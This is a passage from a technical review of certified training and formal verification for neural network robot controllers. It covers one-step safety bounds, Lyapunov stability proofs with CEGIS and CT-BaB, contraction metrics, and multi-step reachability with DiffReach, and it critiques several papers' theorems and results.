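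Most of this saving comes from the path-planning algorithm, which discards unsafe positions and leaves large cells in open space. The first cover therefore has only 5,434 cells before the method bounds any network output. The first refinement adds 1,556 cells for the deeper network and only 102 for the shallower one. Vlantis and Zavlanos did not train a controller on the uniform grid, so the cell counts don't show whether adaptive splitting gives a better controller or saves time.

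Retraining reduced the computed violations, but the experiments don't isolate the reason. The method also refines the cells in every round, so some of the reduction may come from tighter bounds instead of safer actions. The controllers also had different final penalty weights (0.005, 0.01 and 0.002, in the order of the table). The shallower network had the lowest weight, which may be why it improved least.

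The imitation loss, which measures how far the controller departs from the recorded actions, rises by 6 to 7 per cent. Some departure is necessary if those actions lead to unsafe behaviour nearby. How often the robot still reaches the goal would be a more useful measure, but the paper does not report it. In the sample paths shown for the controller with the largest improvement, those near the walls became safer and one far from the walls hardly changed.

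### What the bound guarantees

None of the three controllers reached zero penalty, so the argument for safety at every future step does not apply. The method still bounds how far the robot can stray in a single step that starts in the cover, but if that step ends outside the cover, there is no bound on the next one. The bound therefore does not show whether a robot that goes one centimetre too far will correct itself or keep going. Vlantis and colleagues leave violations over several steps to future work. Other methods, such as the one in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), penalise the growth of reachable sets over many steps during training.

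The penalty would have been hard to reduce to zero, because it also covers the mixed cells along the boundary. The box of next positions is never smaller than the cell it comes from. To move a mixed cell 0.1 metres wide entirely into the safe cell beside it, the controller has to move the robot at least 0.1 metres in one step, which takes an action of at least 10. The recorded actions are probably all smaller than this. The paper gives their size as 10d/(1 − d), where d is the distance to the goal, but this formula is undefined at d = 1, and the minus sign is presumably a misprint for a plus. With a plus sign, the size is always below 10. The penalty therefore requires faster movement near the walls than the data contain, even where a slower move would be safe.

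The unsafe volume does not in general bound the volume of starting positions from which the robot may leave the safe set, although Vlantis and Zavlanos write that it does. A controller can send many starting positions to the same small unsafe area. The total volume of the violating cells would be a valid bound. For the best controller, the number of these cells fell by only 31.6 per cent, while the unsafe volume fell by 84.6 per cent. Retraining thus seems to have made the possible violations much smaller without eliminating most of them.

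The 2023 version adds a theorem that limits the violation from each remaining cell to the chosen tolerance. The limit holds because the new refinement algorithm discards any cell that fails the test at minimum size, whereas the 2021 algorithm keeps such cells. The theorem therefore no longer states that the cells cover all the safe positions.

Discarding cells can also hide a collision. Suppose a corridor has three cells, A, B and C, with A next to the wall. The controller moves the robot from C to B, from B to A and from A into the wall. A fails the test, so the algorithm discards it. B and C pass because one step from either still ends inside the workspace. Both satisfy the theorem, yet a robot that starts in C hits the wall on its third step. To prevent this, the algorithm would have to count A as unsafe and test the remaining cells again. It would then discard B, and discard C in the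 next round.

Another theorem in the 2023 version limits how far the robot can extend outside the workspace at any position in the cover. If no point of the robot is more than r from its centre of rotation and the smallest cells have width ε, the limit is

2r²(1 − cos ε) + 2√2 ε

The first term accounts for rotation and appears to lack a square root. A point at distance r that turns through an angle ε moves by

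r √(2(1 − cos ε))

and the theorem uses the square of this distance. The units show the problem, since the first term is an area and the second a length.

The error matters at the resolution of the experiments. Suppose a robot's corners are 0.5 metres from its centre and a cell spans 0.1 metres in each direction and 36 degrees. Turning through the full angle moves a corner by 0.31 metres, but the theorem's bound for this rotation is only 0.10 metres. The second term is twice the diagonal of the cell, which makes up for only part of this shortfall. A corner can move 0.45 metres between two positions in the cell, while the theorem's total bound is 0.38 metres. Adding the square root corrects the rotation term.

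The same theorem states that the cover extends beyond the safe positions by at most the size of one smallest cell, which can also be false. A square robot one metre wide does not fit into a corridor 0.99 metres wide. But the area that the robot occupies from every position in a cell 0.1 metres wide is at most 0.9 metres across, so it fits. The algorithm therefore labels cells along the whole corridor as mixed and keeps them, although none contains a safe position. The extra cells don't make the one-step bounds unsound, but they add penalties for positions the robot can never occupy. Neither mistake affects the reported changes in unsafe volume, which come directly from the computed boxes.

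### Choosing safe weights cell by cell

In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) obtain a guarantee for all future time steps by deciding which controllers are safe before training one. Within each region where a ReLU network is affine, its action at state x is Kx + b for a fixed matrix K and vector b. Sun and Shoukry divide the state space into fixed cells and the possible values of K and b into groups. For each cell and group, they over-approximate the set of states the system can reach in one step from that cell under any controller in that group.

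The method then works backwards from the obstacles. It marks a cell as unsafe if every group might lead from it to an obstacle or to a cell already marked unsafe, and repeats this until it finds no more unsafe cells. Every remaining cell has at least one group that certainly keeps the system within the remaining cells, so a controller that always uses such a group is safe at every future step. If every group made the same moves as the controller in the corridor with cells A, B and C, the method would mark all three cells as unsafe.

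Sun and Shoukry illustrate the choice of groups with an example that has three cells and two groups. From the first cell, only the second group can lead to the obstacle, so a controller there has to use the first group. From the second cell, both groups are safe. From the third, both can lead to the obstacle, so the method excludes that cell from the permitted starting states.

Each remaining cell then gets its own small network, trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. After training, the method adjusts the last layer's weights so that K and b lie in the chosen group throughout the cell. The hidden layers determine where the affine regions lie, and within each region K and b depend linearly on the last layer's weights, so a linear program can find the adjustment while keeping the change in the network's actions small. This step enforces safety no matter how badly the network has learned,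 whereas the penalty of Vlantis and Zavlanos only encourages safety.

Sun and Shoukry tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot described by two coordinates and a heading. With 552 cells and 160 groups, computing the reachable sets took 53 seconds, and finding the possible transitions between cells took another 82. Training the networks, one with four hidden neurons for each usable cell, took 463 seconds. Networks trained by ordinary imitation, including one with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, hit obstacles from starting positions where the method's networks avoided them. The method also steered a small robotic car around a track for several laps, allowing for errors in the model of the car's motion.

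Sun and Shoukry's stronger guarantee has drawbacks. Their final controller switches between networks at the borders between cells, so its actions can jump there, whereas Vlantis and Zavlanos train one smooth network. Vlantis and Zavlanos's method also handles a robot with a shape, while they describe Sun and Shoukry's as limited to a robot that is a single point. Because Sun and Shoukry's safety test must hold for a whole group of controllers at once, it may exclude cells from which a particular controller would be safe.

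Vlantis and Zavlanos also object that Sun and Shoukry's method relies on having enough training data. Reaching the goal does depend on the data, and Sun and Shoukry do not guarantee it and have to verify it separately. But safety follows from the adjustment of the weights, whatever the data.

Both methods need much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Sun and Shoukry report results for up to ten variables, with 69 cells for two variables and 17,664 for ten. The count doubles with each added variable, which means they cut each new variable's range only once. Even so, working out the transitions for ten variables took 2.7 hours. Doubling the number of cells roughly quadrupled the time for this step, probably because it compares every cell with every other, although they describe the running time as linear in the number of cells. Cutting the range of each of the eight added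 variables into ten parts instead of two would produce 6.9 billion cells.

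## Proving stability over a whole region

A controller can keep a robot from hitting walls without ever bringing it to its goal. Stability requires the system to settle at a chosen state, called the equilibrium, such as a pendulum balanced upright or a quadrotor hovering in place. The usual proof must cover every state in a region but involves only one step from each, so we can check it by bounding and splitting.

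### A quantity that falls at every step

A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number, much like an energy, that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If V falls by at least a fixed fraction at every step, it shrinks towards zero and the system approaches the equilibrium.

Suppose the state is a single number x, and the controller and the system together move it to

x⁺ = (x + x³)/2

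The state moves from 0.5 to 0.31, then 0.17, and so on towards zero, but a state starting at 2 jumps to 5 and then to 65. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. Here it contains every x strictly between −1 and 1.

If V(x) = |x| must fall by at least 10 per cent per step, then V(x⁺) ≤ 0.9 V(x). Dividing by |x| gives (1 + x²)/2 ≤ 0.9, which holds when |x| is at most 0.89. This V therefore proves stability for most, but not all, of the region of attraction.

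For a neural controller nobody knows a suitable V in advance, so researchers train one together with the controller. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use either a quadratic function or a network φ in the form

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

where x* is the equilibrium, R is a trainable matrix and ε is a small positive number. Whatever the weights, this V is zero at x* and positive elsewhere, so only the fall remains to be proved.

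### Stability as an inequality over a box

A verifier needs a box B of states to check. Within B, the candidate for the certified region is

S = { x in B : V(x) < ρ }

for some threshold ρ. Yang and colleagues require every x in B to satisfy at least one of two conditions. Either V(x) ≥ ρ, so that x lies outside S, or the next state x⁺ is still in B and V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), where κ is the fraction by which V must fall. A system that starts in S then has a lower V after one step and is still in B, so it is still in S. The same argument applies to every later step, so V shrinks towards zero and S lies inside the region of attraction.

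Both conditions fit into one function:

g(x) = min{ ρ − V(x), max(0, V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + h(x⁺) }

Here h(x⁺) is the total distance by which the coordinates of x⁺ lie outside B. Stability follows if g(x) ≤ 0 everywhere in B. This condition has the same form as the requirement y ≤ t that the recursive algorithm checks.

Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in B and then looked for the largest set of the form V < ρ that stayed within B. In the example with B = [−1.2, 1.2], that requirement fails because V does not fall fast enough beyond 0.89, but the weaker requirement holds with ρ = 0.89. The old approach loses part of the region even when V falls everywhere. Yang and colleagues give an example of a provably stable square B of area 4, where the old approach certifies only the circle inside it, with area 3.14. For a quadrotor with six state variables, a search always found violations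 of the old requirement during training, so there was nothing to verify.

States near the equilibrium are the hardest to verify, because V(x⁺) and V(x) both approach zero there and even a small over-approximation can make the proof fail. With interval bounds in the one-dimensional example, V(x⁺) is at most 0.408 and V(x) is at least 0.4 on the cell [0.4, 0.6], so the upper bound on V(x⁺) − 0.9 V(x) is 0.048 and the proof fails. Splitting the cell at 0.5 gives upper bounds of −0.048 and −0.042, which prove both halves. But on a cell [0, h] the bound is (h + h³)/2, which is positive for every h, so splitting never completes the proof.

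Linear bounds can succeed there. Since x³ ≤ h²x on [0, h],

V(x⁺) − 0.9 V(x) ≤ (h²/2 − 0.4) x

and the right-hand side is never positive if h is at most 0.89. This works only if the equilibrium lies on the edge of the cell, because |x| has a kink at zero. Yang and colleagues check their networks with α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier based on linear bounds, and changed its splitting rule to favour cuts at the equilibrium.

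A proof can also leave out the difficult states. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) exclude a small set around the equilibrium and prove that the Lyapunov function decreases outside it. This shows that the system reaches the set, but not that it converges to the equilibrium.

### Training on points that violate the condition

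Most methods use counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which trains V and the controller on counterexamples, here states where g is positive. Each training round searches for such states, adds them to a collection and adjusts the weights to reduce g on the whole collection. A verifier checks the result at the end.

Older versions used slow exact solvers to find the counterexamples. Yang and colleagues replaced them with PGD, the gradient search used in adversarial training, and ran the verifier only after training. They also penalised large weights to make verification easier, started with a small box and enlarged it gradually, and added a loss that pulls chosen states into S. Without such a loss, training could satisfy the condition by making V so large that S contains almost nothing.

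They were the first to prove stability for neural controllers that cannot observe the full state. Their pendulum controller receives only the angle, and their quadrotor controller receives distances from a lidar sensor. In both, a second network, called an observer, estimates the state. The proof has to cover every combination of true state and estimation error. This doubles the number of variables, from two to four for the pendulum and from four to eight for this simplified quadrotor.

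A proof also depends on checking the right set of states, and Yang and colleagues found that the code for an earlier method by Wu and colleagues skipped too many. For a small aircraft with six state variables, the region to check was a box extending 1 from the equilibrium in each direction. The code was supposed to skip only states in which every coordinate is within 0.1 of the equilibrium. It instead skipped every state in which at least one coordinate is that close, which excluded about 47 per cent of the box rather than a millionth. After the mistake was corrected, training no longer succeeded on this system.

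Counterexample-guided training also needs a good starting point. Li and colleagues found that without one, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. Many methods therefore start from a linear controller, which engineers can compute with standard formulas but which may stabilise only a small region. Li's group instead adds a first training stage that draws states from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region and enlarges the box along simulated trajectories. Their certified regions were 5 to 150,000 times larger by volume than those of the methods they compared against.

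The remaining states can still be hard to verify after individual violations are removed. If g is only slightly below zero over much of the box, no search will find a counterexample, but a verifier needs very small cells to prove that none exists. CT-BaB addresses this by training on cells.

### How CT-BaB trains on cells

CT-BaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, stands for certified training with branch-and-bound. Its training examples are cells that together cover B, and its main loss is a certified upper bound ḡ on g over each cell. Training proceeds as follows:

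1. Cut B into a uniform grid, with about as many cells as fit in one training batch (30,000).
2. For each cell in a batch, compute ḡ with linear bounds, using IBP for the limits of the hidden neurons. Also run ten steps of PGD inside the cell to look for the state with the highest g.
3. Update the controller and V together to reduce the loss.
4. After each pass through the cells, halve every cell whose ḡ is still positive. To choose the side, try each one, add up the losses of the two halves, and keep the cut with the lowest total.
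5. Repeat from step 2 with the new set of cells.

The loss is

average over cells of [ max(0, ḡ + ε) + λ max(0, g at the state PGD found + ε) ] + region loss

where ε and λ are both 0.0001. The search term helps to remove actual violations quickly, so that the certified term can concentrate on making the condition provable. The region loss applies when too few randomly drawn states have V below ρ. The target share is 60 to 90 per cent of the box for the systems with two state variables that Shi and colleagues tested, and 10 per cent for the larger ones.

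Unlike ART, CT-BaB halves every unproved cell and averages the losses instead of adding them, so the loss does not grow merely because there are more cells. But the average gives more weight to difficult parts of the box, because those parts are split into more cells.

CT-BaB doesn't have to prove every cell during training. Afterwards, α,β-CROWN checks the fixed networks and splits further where necessary. It can start from the training cells instead of the undivided box, which avoids repeating the search for where small cells are needed. The final check includes the cells already proved during training.

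### What CT-BaB gains

The published version compares the running times with those of Yang and colleagues:

| System | Variables in the proof | CEGIS: training | CEGIS: verification | CT-BaB: training | CT-BaB: verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 min | 33 s | 1.7 min | 1.8 s |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 7.3 min | 94 s | 11.8 min | 5.3 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 12.4 min | 39 s | 3.3 min | 3.0 s |
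| Quadrotor | 6 | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 1.5 h | 49 s |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 2.0 h | 0.8 h |

Both quadrotors move in a vertical plane. The certified region is 16 times larger than with CEGIS for the first quadrotor and 164 times larger for the second.

The 2025 conference abstract of the same work, *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound*, reports that verification of the six-variable quadrotor is more than 5 times faster and that its region is 16 times larger. The region figure is still current, but verification time has since fallen from 11.5 minutes to 49 seconds, which is about 80 times faster than the baseline. Shi and colleagues say that starting the final verification from the training cells speeds it up significantly.

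These speed-ups don't include training time. For the six-variable quadrotor, CT-BaB is slower overall, taking 1.51 hours in total against 1.24 for CEGIS. It saves a lot of time only with lidar, where it takes 2.8 hours against 9.0 for CEGIS.

The speed-up on the pendulum may also have little to do with the networks. In the earlier version, both methods took about half a minute to verify the pendulum, mostly to start the verifier. CT-BaB's time has since dropped from 32 seconds to 1.8, while the CEGIS time is still the 33 seconds that Yang's group published in 2024. Changes to the verifier or to how the time is measured could explain most of this difference.

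The larger regions are clearer evidence, although volume exaggerates the gain when there are many variables. If a region grows equally in every direction, 16 times the volume means it is 1.6 times as wide in six dimensions, and 164 times the volume means it is 1.9 times as wide in eight.

According to the earlier version, the pendulum's certified region covers 86 per cent of its box, up from 41.5 per cent with CEGIS. The quadrotor's covers only about 2 per cent, up from 0.1 per cent but well short of the 10 per cent that training aims for. Shi and colleagues estimate these volumes by counting grid points, but the stability proof covers every state in the region.

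The earlier version also reports how many cells training created:

| System | Cells at the start | Cells at the end | Proved at the end of training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 58,080 | 68,686 | 100 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 58,080 | 657,043 | 100 |
| Vehicle, wide steering limit | 40,400 | 7,586,381 | 94.95 |
| Vehicle, narrow steering limit | 40,400 | 222,831 | 99.97 |
| Quadrotor | 46,336 | 34,092,930 | 88.18 |

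The verifier later proved the remaining cells by splitting them further, including about four million for the quadrotor. Factors other than the number of state variables also matter, since two versions of the same vehicle differ by a factor of 34. Most of the splitting takes place at states where at least one coordinate is close to its equilibrium value, the same states that the faulty code for the small aircraft skipped.

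An ablation in the earlier version, which the published paper does not repeat, tests the splitting rule on the quadrotor:

| Splitting | Cells at the end | Proved, among cells that may overlap S (%) | Fully verified | Volume of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side chosen by trying each | 34.1 million | 86.95 | yes | 54.39 |
| Longest side | 20.5 million | 55.62 | no | 0.0095 |
| Fine uniform grid, never split | 64.9 million | 38.29 | no | 0.08 |

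The uniform grid has nearly twice as many cells, yet its region is almost 700 times smaller and still unproved. More than 99.9 per cent of its cells satisfy the condition, but mostly because they lie outside S, where there is nothing to prove. When Shi and colleagues increased the weight on region size for the two failed versions, many actual violations remained after training.

This is strong evidence that choosing the side well matters, since the first two versions differ only in that choice. The comparison with the uniform grid is harder to interpret, because training may have used each grid cell only a few times. With batches of about 30,000 cells, one pass through the grid's 65 million cells takes more than 2,000 steps. Adaptive splitting starts with few cells and can make many passes while the networks are changing most.

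CT-BaB trains from random weights and needs no initial linear controller, which makes it easier to apply to new systems. However, the results do not show that training on cells is always better than training on points, because the comparison uses only one counterexample-guided method, and Li and colleagues obtained much larger regions by choosing better points.

### Making all trajectories converge

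A Lyapunov function proves convergence to one known equilibrium. Contraction instead means that any two trajectories of the system approach each other exponentially. This is useful for following a moving target, because if the planned path is a trajectory of the controlled system, the actual path converges to it.

The methods below describe motion in continuous time, where the state x changes at rate ẋ = f(x). With a single state variable, the system contracts at rate c if the slope of f is at most −c everywhere. The higher of two nearby states then has the lower rate of change, so the gap between them shrinks.

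With several variables, the slope becomes the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of all partial derivatives of f. It also helps to measure distance in a way that varies with the state, using a positive definite matrix M(x) called a contraction metric. The condition is that

A(x) = M(x)J(x) + J(x)ᵀM(x) + Ṁ(x) + 2cM(x)

has no positive eigenvalue at any state, where Ṁ(x) is the rate at which M changes as the system moves.

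In *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, Davydov (2025) trains one network for the controller and another for M, and checks the condition one cell at a time. IBP bounds each neuron's input, which in turn bounds the slope of its activation function. Multiplying the ranges of slopes by the weight matrices, layer by layer, bounds the network's Jacobian. Interval arithmetic then combines all the terms into lower and upper bounds on every entry of A.

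Davydov turns these limits into a matrix G. Its diagonal entries are the upper limits of A's diagonal entries, and its other entries are the largest absolute values that A's entries can take. If G has no positive eigenvalue, neither does A anywhere in the cell. For example, suppose A is a 2-by-2 matrix whose diagonal entries lie between −3 and −2 and whose off-diagonal entries lie between −1 and 0.5. Then G has −2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so A has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the cell.

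If a cell fails, the verifier can halve every side and test the 2ⁿ smaller cells, where n is the number of state variables. The training loss is the sum of the positive eigenvalues of G over all cells. When this loss reaches zero, the networks are certified without a separate verifier.

The only experiment uses an upright pendulum and a grid of 16² = 256 equal cells. Training began with a small box around the equilibrium and enlarged it each time the loss reached zero. If the loss did not reach zero within 2,000 epochs, the method added two divisions to each side of the grid, so it refined the grid uniformly during training instead of targeting difficult cells. After 20,000 epochs, the certified box covered angles up to 160 degrees from upright and speeds up to 5.33 radians per second. The motor could produce four times the largest torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum, which makes the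 task easier.

With three or more variables, the test may fail at every cell size. If A is a 3-by-3 matrix whose entries are all −1, it has no positive eigenvalue, but G has −1 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and its largest eigenvalue is 1. This experiment cannot show the weakness because it has only two variables. In that case, replacing the off-diagonal entry of A by its absolute value leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so the test becomes exact as the cells shrink.

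Davydov also sets c to zero to simplify the analysis. With c at zero, the test proves only that trajectories do not move apart, but it works for a positive c too.

### Ten state variables and a hundred cells

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) improve both the bound on the matrix and the eigenvalue test. They write the metric as M = ΘᵀΘ + aI, where a network produces Θ, and bound a matrix whose symmetric part is half of A, rather than A itself. This matrix has fewer repeated terms, and interval methods treat each occurrence of a repeated term as independent, which loosens the bound.

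Their example with one variable and a = 0 shows the effect. The two expressions below are equal:

Θ²J + JΘ² + ΘΘ̇ + Θ̇Θ + 2cΘ²

2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + c))

Suppose Θ lies in [0.5, 1], its rate of change Θ̇ lies in [−2, −1.5], J lies in [−1, 1], and c = 0.5. Interval arithmetic bounds the first expression by [−5.75, 1.5] and the second by [−5, 0]. Only the second bound proves contraction, and it requires no splitting.

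The eigenvalue test uses a theorem about matrices whose entries lie in given intervals. Checking every combination of lower and upper limits for an n-by-n matrix would take 2^(n²) checks, more than 10³⁰ for n = 10. The theorem reduces this to 2ⁿ suitably chosen combinations, or 1,024 for n = 10. The test gives the exact worst case for the intervals, so it avoids the weakness of Davydov's G.

Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a controller for a quadrotor whose ten state variables are its position and velocity along three axes, three angles and the thrust. The certified box is 20 metres wide in each position coordinate and allows speeds of up to 5 metres per second along each axis and tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. They divided only the two tilt angles, each into ten parts, which gave 100 cells. Dividing all ten variables this finely would have given ten billion cells. Training with CROWN-style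 linear bounds in the loss took 644 seconds on a desktop graphics card.

Cutting only two variables works partly because, in the quadrotor model, acceleration depends on the tilt angles through sines and cosines but not on position or velocity. The controller and the metric can still depend on position and velocity in complicated ways, so training has to keep their bounds tight over the full range of positions and velocities. For a system that is strongly nonlinear in every variable, 100 cells might not be enough.

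The certified rate, c = 0.1, is slow. At that rate, the distance between two trajectories, measured using M, takes about seven seconds to halve. The eigenvalues of M may range from 1 to 50, so the ordinary Euclidean distance could first grow by a factor of up to √50, or about 7, and might be guaranteed to return to its starting value only after almost 20 seconds.

The guarantee also applies only while trajectories stay in the box, and the method does not prove that they do. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a sufficient condition, which is that if every state within Euclidean distance r of the planned path lies in the box, a trajectory that starts within r/√50 of the path stays in the box. For a path that keeps the quadrotor level, the tilt limit of 0.39 radians restricts r to 0.39, so the condition allows a starting error of at most about 0.055. If the only error is in position, that is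 5.5 centimetres in a box 20 metres wide. The true limit may be much larger, since this calculation uses the worst case for the metric. In simulations from random states in the box, some trajectories left it, but the controller brought them back and they converged to the planned path.

CT-BaB proves that the state converges and stays in the certified region, and its controllers respect limits on the motor's output. The ten-variable method doesn't guarantee that the state stays in the region or that the controller respects such limits. This makes its proof easier, which partly explains why it uses far fewer cells. The next section covers how to prove that a system stays in a set.

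### What the proofs assume about the system

All these proofs apply to a mathematical model of the system. CT-BaB assumes the rule for the next state is known exactly, including constants such as the pendulum's mass of 0.15 and its friction of 0.1. Its models advance in steps of 0.05 or 0.01 seconds, whereas a real pendulum moves continuously. In the versions with an observer, only the initial estimate of the state may be wrong, and the sensor has no noise.

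A Lyapunov proof tolerates some model error because V has to fall by a fixed fraction. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the true next state can differ from the model's by up to 0.01. Then |x| after each step is at most 0.9 times its previous value plus 0.01, so it falls to about 0.1 or less but may not reach zero. A verifier could certify this result directly by treating the error as an extra input, but this would add a dimension to every cell.

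The two contraction methods need interval bounds on the system's motion and its derivatives over each cell. These are easy to derive for a pendulum, and software can compute them for many other formulas. Davydov also assumes that the control input enters the equations linearly, with fixed coefficients. The path-following guarantee for the quadrotor also requires linear inputs, and it restricts the metric. Making the metric independent of the thrust and the angles satisfies this restriction.

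Contraction gives a similar tolerance for model errors. If trajectories contract at rate c under an ordinary distance measure, a disturbance that changes the state's velocity by at most w eventually causes an error of at most w/c, as long as the trajectories stay in the certified region. At c = 0.1, this bound is 10w, and a metric that varies with the state can make the bound larger.

### How the cost grows with the number of variables

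Proofs of stability for neural controllers are limited to small systems. Yang and colleagues report that earlier methods with exact solvers handled systems with two to four state variables. CT-BaB's largest example has eight. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) describes verification in high dimensions as a challenge for α,β-CROWN. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses mixed-integer programs instead of dividing the region into cells, and it also leaves larger systems to future work.

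Tighter bounds can delay the growth in the number of cells. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) compares two ways to bound a smooth network over a cell. The simpler bound takes the output at the centre and adds the steepest possible slope times the distance to the edge, so its error shrinks in proportion to the cell's width. The tighter bound uses the slope at the centre and a limit on the curvature, so its error shrinks with the square of the width. Making the error 100 times smaller requires cells 100 times narrower with the simpler bound, but only 10 times narrower with the tighter one. If a verifier cuts all six dimensions equally, that means a trillion times as many cells for the first and a million times as many for the second.

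Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on neurons instead of states for larger systems, as verifiers of image classifiers do, but they have not tested this in training. The quadrotor with ten variables shows that splitting only a few of them can be enough. However, the number of checks in its eigenvalue test grows exponentially, from 1,024 per cell with ten variables to about a million with 20 and about a billion with 30.

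## Training for safety over many time steps

A robot crossing a room needs a safety guarantee for the whole trip, but the bound for the wall-avoiding robot covered only one step. The direct way to extend it is to bound the states the system can reach after one step, then after two, and so on up to a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. This is difficult because each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation, so the excess builds up.

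### Why the bounds grow

Suppose a system with two state variables rotates every state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step. It starts in the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1, which has an area of 4. After one step, the reachable set is the same square rotated by 45 degrees. The smallest axis-aligned box around it runs from −√2 to √2 in both directions and has an area of 8.

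After the second step, the true set is the original square again. But a verifier that kept only the box must rotate the whole box, including corners the system cannot reach. The smallest box around the result runs from −2 to 2, with an area of 16. Nothing in the system expands, yet the box's area doubles at every step, and after 20 steps it is about a million times too large. Researchers call this the wrapping effect.

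Splitting the same rotation into smaller steps makes the box grow more. Two turns of 45 degrees make it twice as wide, while nine turns of 10 degrees, which add up to the same quarter turn, make it 3.8 times as wide.

Splitting the starting set helps for a while. If we cut the square into four equal cells, then after two steps their boxes together span −1.5 to 1.5, which halves the excess. But each cell's box keeps growing at the same rate, so keeping the excess constant over a long horizon requires about twice as many cells for each extra step.

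Training can reduce the growth of the box. If the controller also pulls every state 30 per cent closer to the origin at each step, the box's width is multiplied by 0.7 × √2, or about 0.99, so the box stops growing. A loss based on bounds over many steps therefore favours controllers that draw nearby states together quickly, even where the task does not require it.

### Keeping track of dependence

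Another remedy is to avoid boxes where possible. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, which Keyi Shen and Glen Chou presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS) conference in July 2026, describes a tool called DiffReach. It represents the reachable set as a linear Taylor model,

c + Az + I

where every entry of z lies between −1 and 1 and I is a box that covers all approximation errors. The vector z describes where in the starting set the system began, so A records how the state variables vary together. In the rotating example, each step multiplies A by a rotation matrix and leaves I at zero, so there is no growth.

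For motion in continuous time, DiffReach approximates the path over a short interval and then checks the approximation against the equations of motion. Suppose x changes at rate −x, starts at some x₀ between −1 and 1, and moves for 0.1 seconds. A straight-line approximation is x₀ − x₀τ at time τ. Assume that the true path stays within 0.01 of this line. Integrating the rate of change along every such path gives paths within 0.006 of the line, with 0.005 due to curvature and 0.001 due to the assumed error. Since 0.006 is smaller than 0.01, the assumption is justified, and repeating the calculation lowers the error to about 0.0056. If the result had been larger than 0.01, DiffReach would have tried again with a larger assumed error.

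For the neural network, DiffReach uses CROWN but forces the upper and lower lines to have the same slope. Two parallel lines amount to one line plus an interval, so the network's output is also a Taylor model. To accept a Taylor model as input, DiffReach places the map c + Az + r in front of the network and treats z and r as the inputs, with r ranging over the box I. Earlier tools that combined Taylor models with CROWN converted the set to a box when passing it from one to the other, which discarded its dependence on z.

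Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with plain CROWN over ten steps of a randomly initialised network. CROWN gave slightly tighter sets because it bounded all the steps jointly, but DiffReach was about 100 times as fast. On a quadrotor, an interval-based tool returned infinite bounds for up to 95 per cent of the starting sets.

### A penalty on the width of the tube

DiffReach can differentiate its bounds, so they can enter a training loss:

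training loss = prediction error + λ · ln(1 + total width)

The total width is the sum of the reachable set's widths over all state variables and steps, and the loss averages the logarithm of this total over many runs. The logarithm keeps the enormous sets common early in training from dominating the gradient. Training starts with a horizon of one step and gradually lengthens it. It also starts with a large ball of initial states and shrinks it, whereas certified training of classifiers starts with a small ball and enlarges it.

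Shen and Chou use this loss to train a model of the system. To train a controller, they use a similar loss with a tracking error in place of the prediction error. The penalty can favor an inaccurate model. If small errors persist in the real system, a model in which they die out has narrower reachable sets and a lower penalty. The prediction error limits this distortion but does not rule it out. The guarantees apply to the learned model, and Shen and Chou suggest adding measured bounds on its error.

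They tested the method on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block across a table. For 1,000 random starting sets, they compared the certified volume with the volume of a box around 64 simulated runs of the true system. Training with the penalty brought the certified volume much closer to the simulated one and only slightly reduced prediction and tracking accuracy.

A planner then used the trained models to choose actions, with an extra penalty for reachable sets that were large or touched a forbidden area. Under small disturbances, it did no better than an ordinary planner with ordinary models. Under large disturbances, it succeeded more often, especially with the quadrotor. The planner also ran on a real robot arm at about ten plans per second, but that test was only qualitative.

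### Splitting only after training

The training algorithm bounds each starting set as a whole. Shen and Chou split sets only when evaluating the finished networks. The table shows the median ratio of the certified volume to the volume found by dense sampling, over quadrotor trajectories with finite bounds. The split version divides the starting set into eight parts along the quadrotor's three angles.

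| Length of horizon | Learned model, no splitting | Controller in continuous time, no splitting | Controller in continuous time, eight parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.32 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 2× | 1.32 | 2.16 | 2.98 |
| 3× | 1.88 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| 4× | 1.89 | 3.87 | 3.04 |
| 5× | 1.89 | 18.6 | 6.2 |

Splitting also reduced the share of continuous-time trajectories with infinite bounds from 42 to 24 per cent. This result is clearer than the ratios, which exclude those trajectories and so cover different sets with and without splitting. At twice the normal horizon, splitting appears to worsen the ratio, probably because it gives finite but loose bounds to difficult trajectories that are excluded without splitting. This difference can't easily explain the drop from 18.6 to 6.2, since the added trajectories should have raised the ratio.

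Splitting added little running time, because a graphics processor can bound the parts in parallel. In a separate test, eight parts reduced the volume from 92 to 28 and raised the running time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. The gain was smaller for an arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, where 512 parts removed 29 per cent of the excess width in one direction and 54 per cent in the other, and took seven times as long. The quadrotor results suggest that splitting would be fast enough to use during training, but Shen and Chou do not report trying it.

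### Lengthening the horizon in stages

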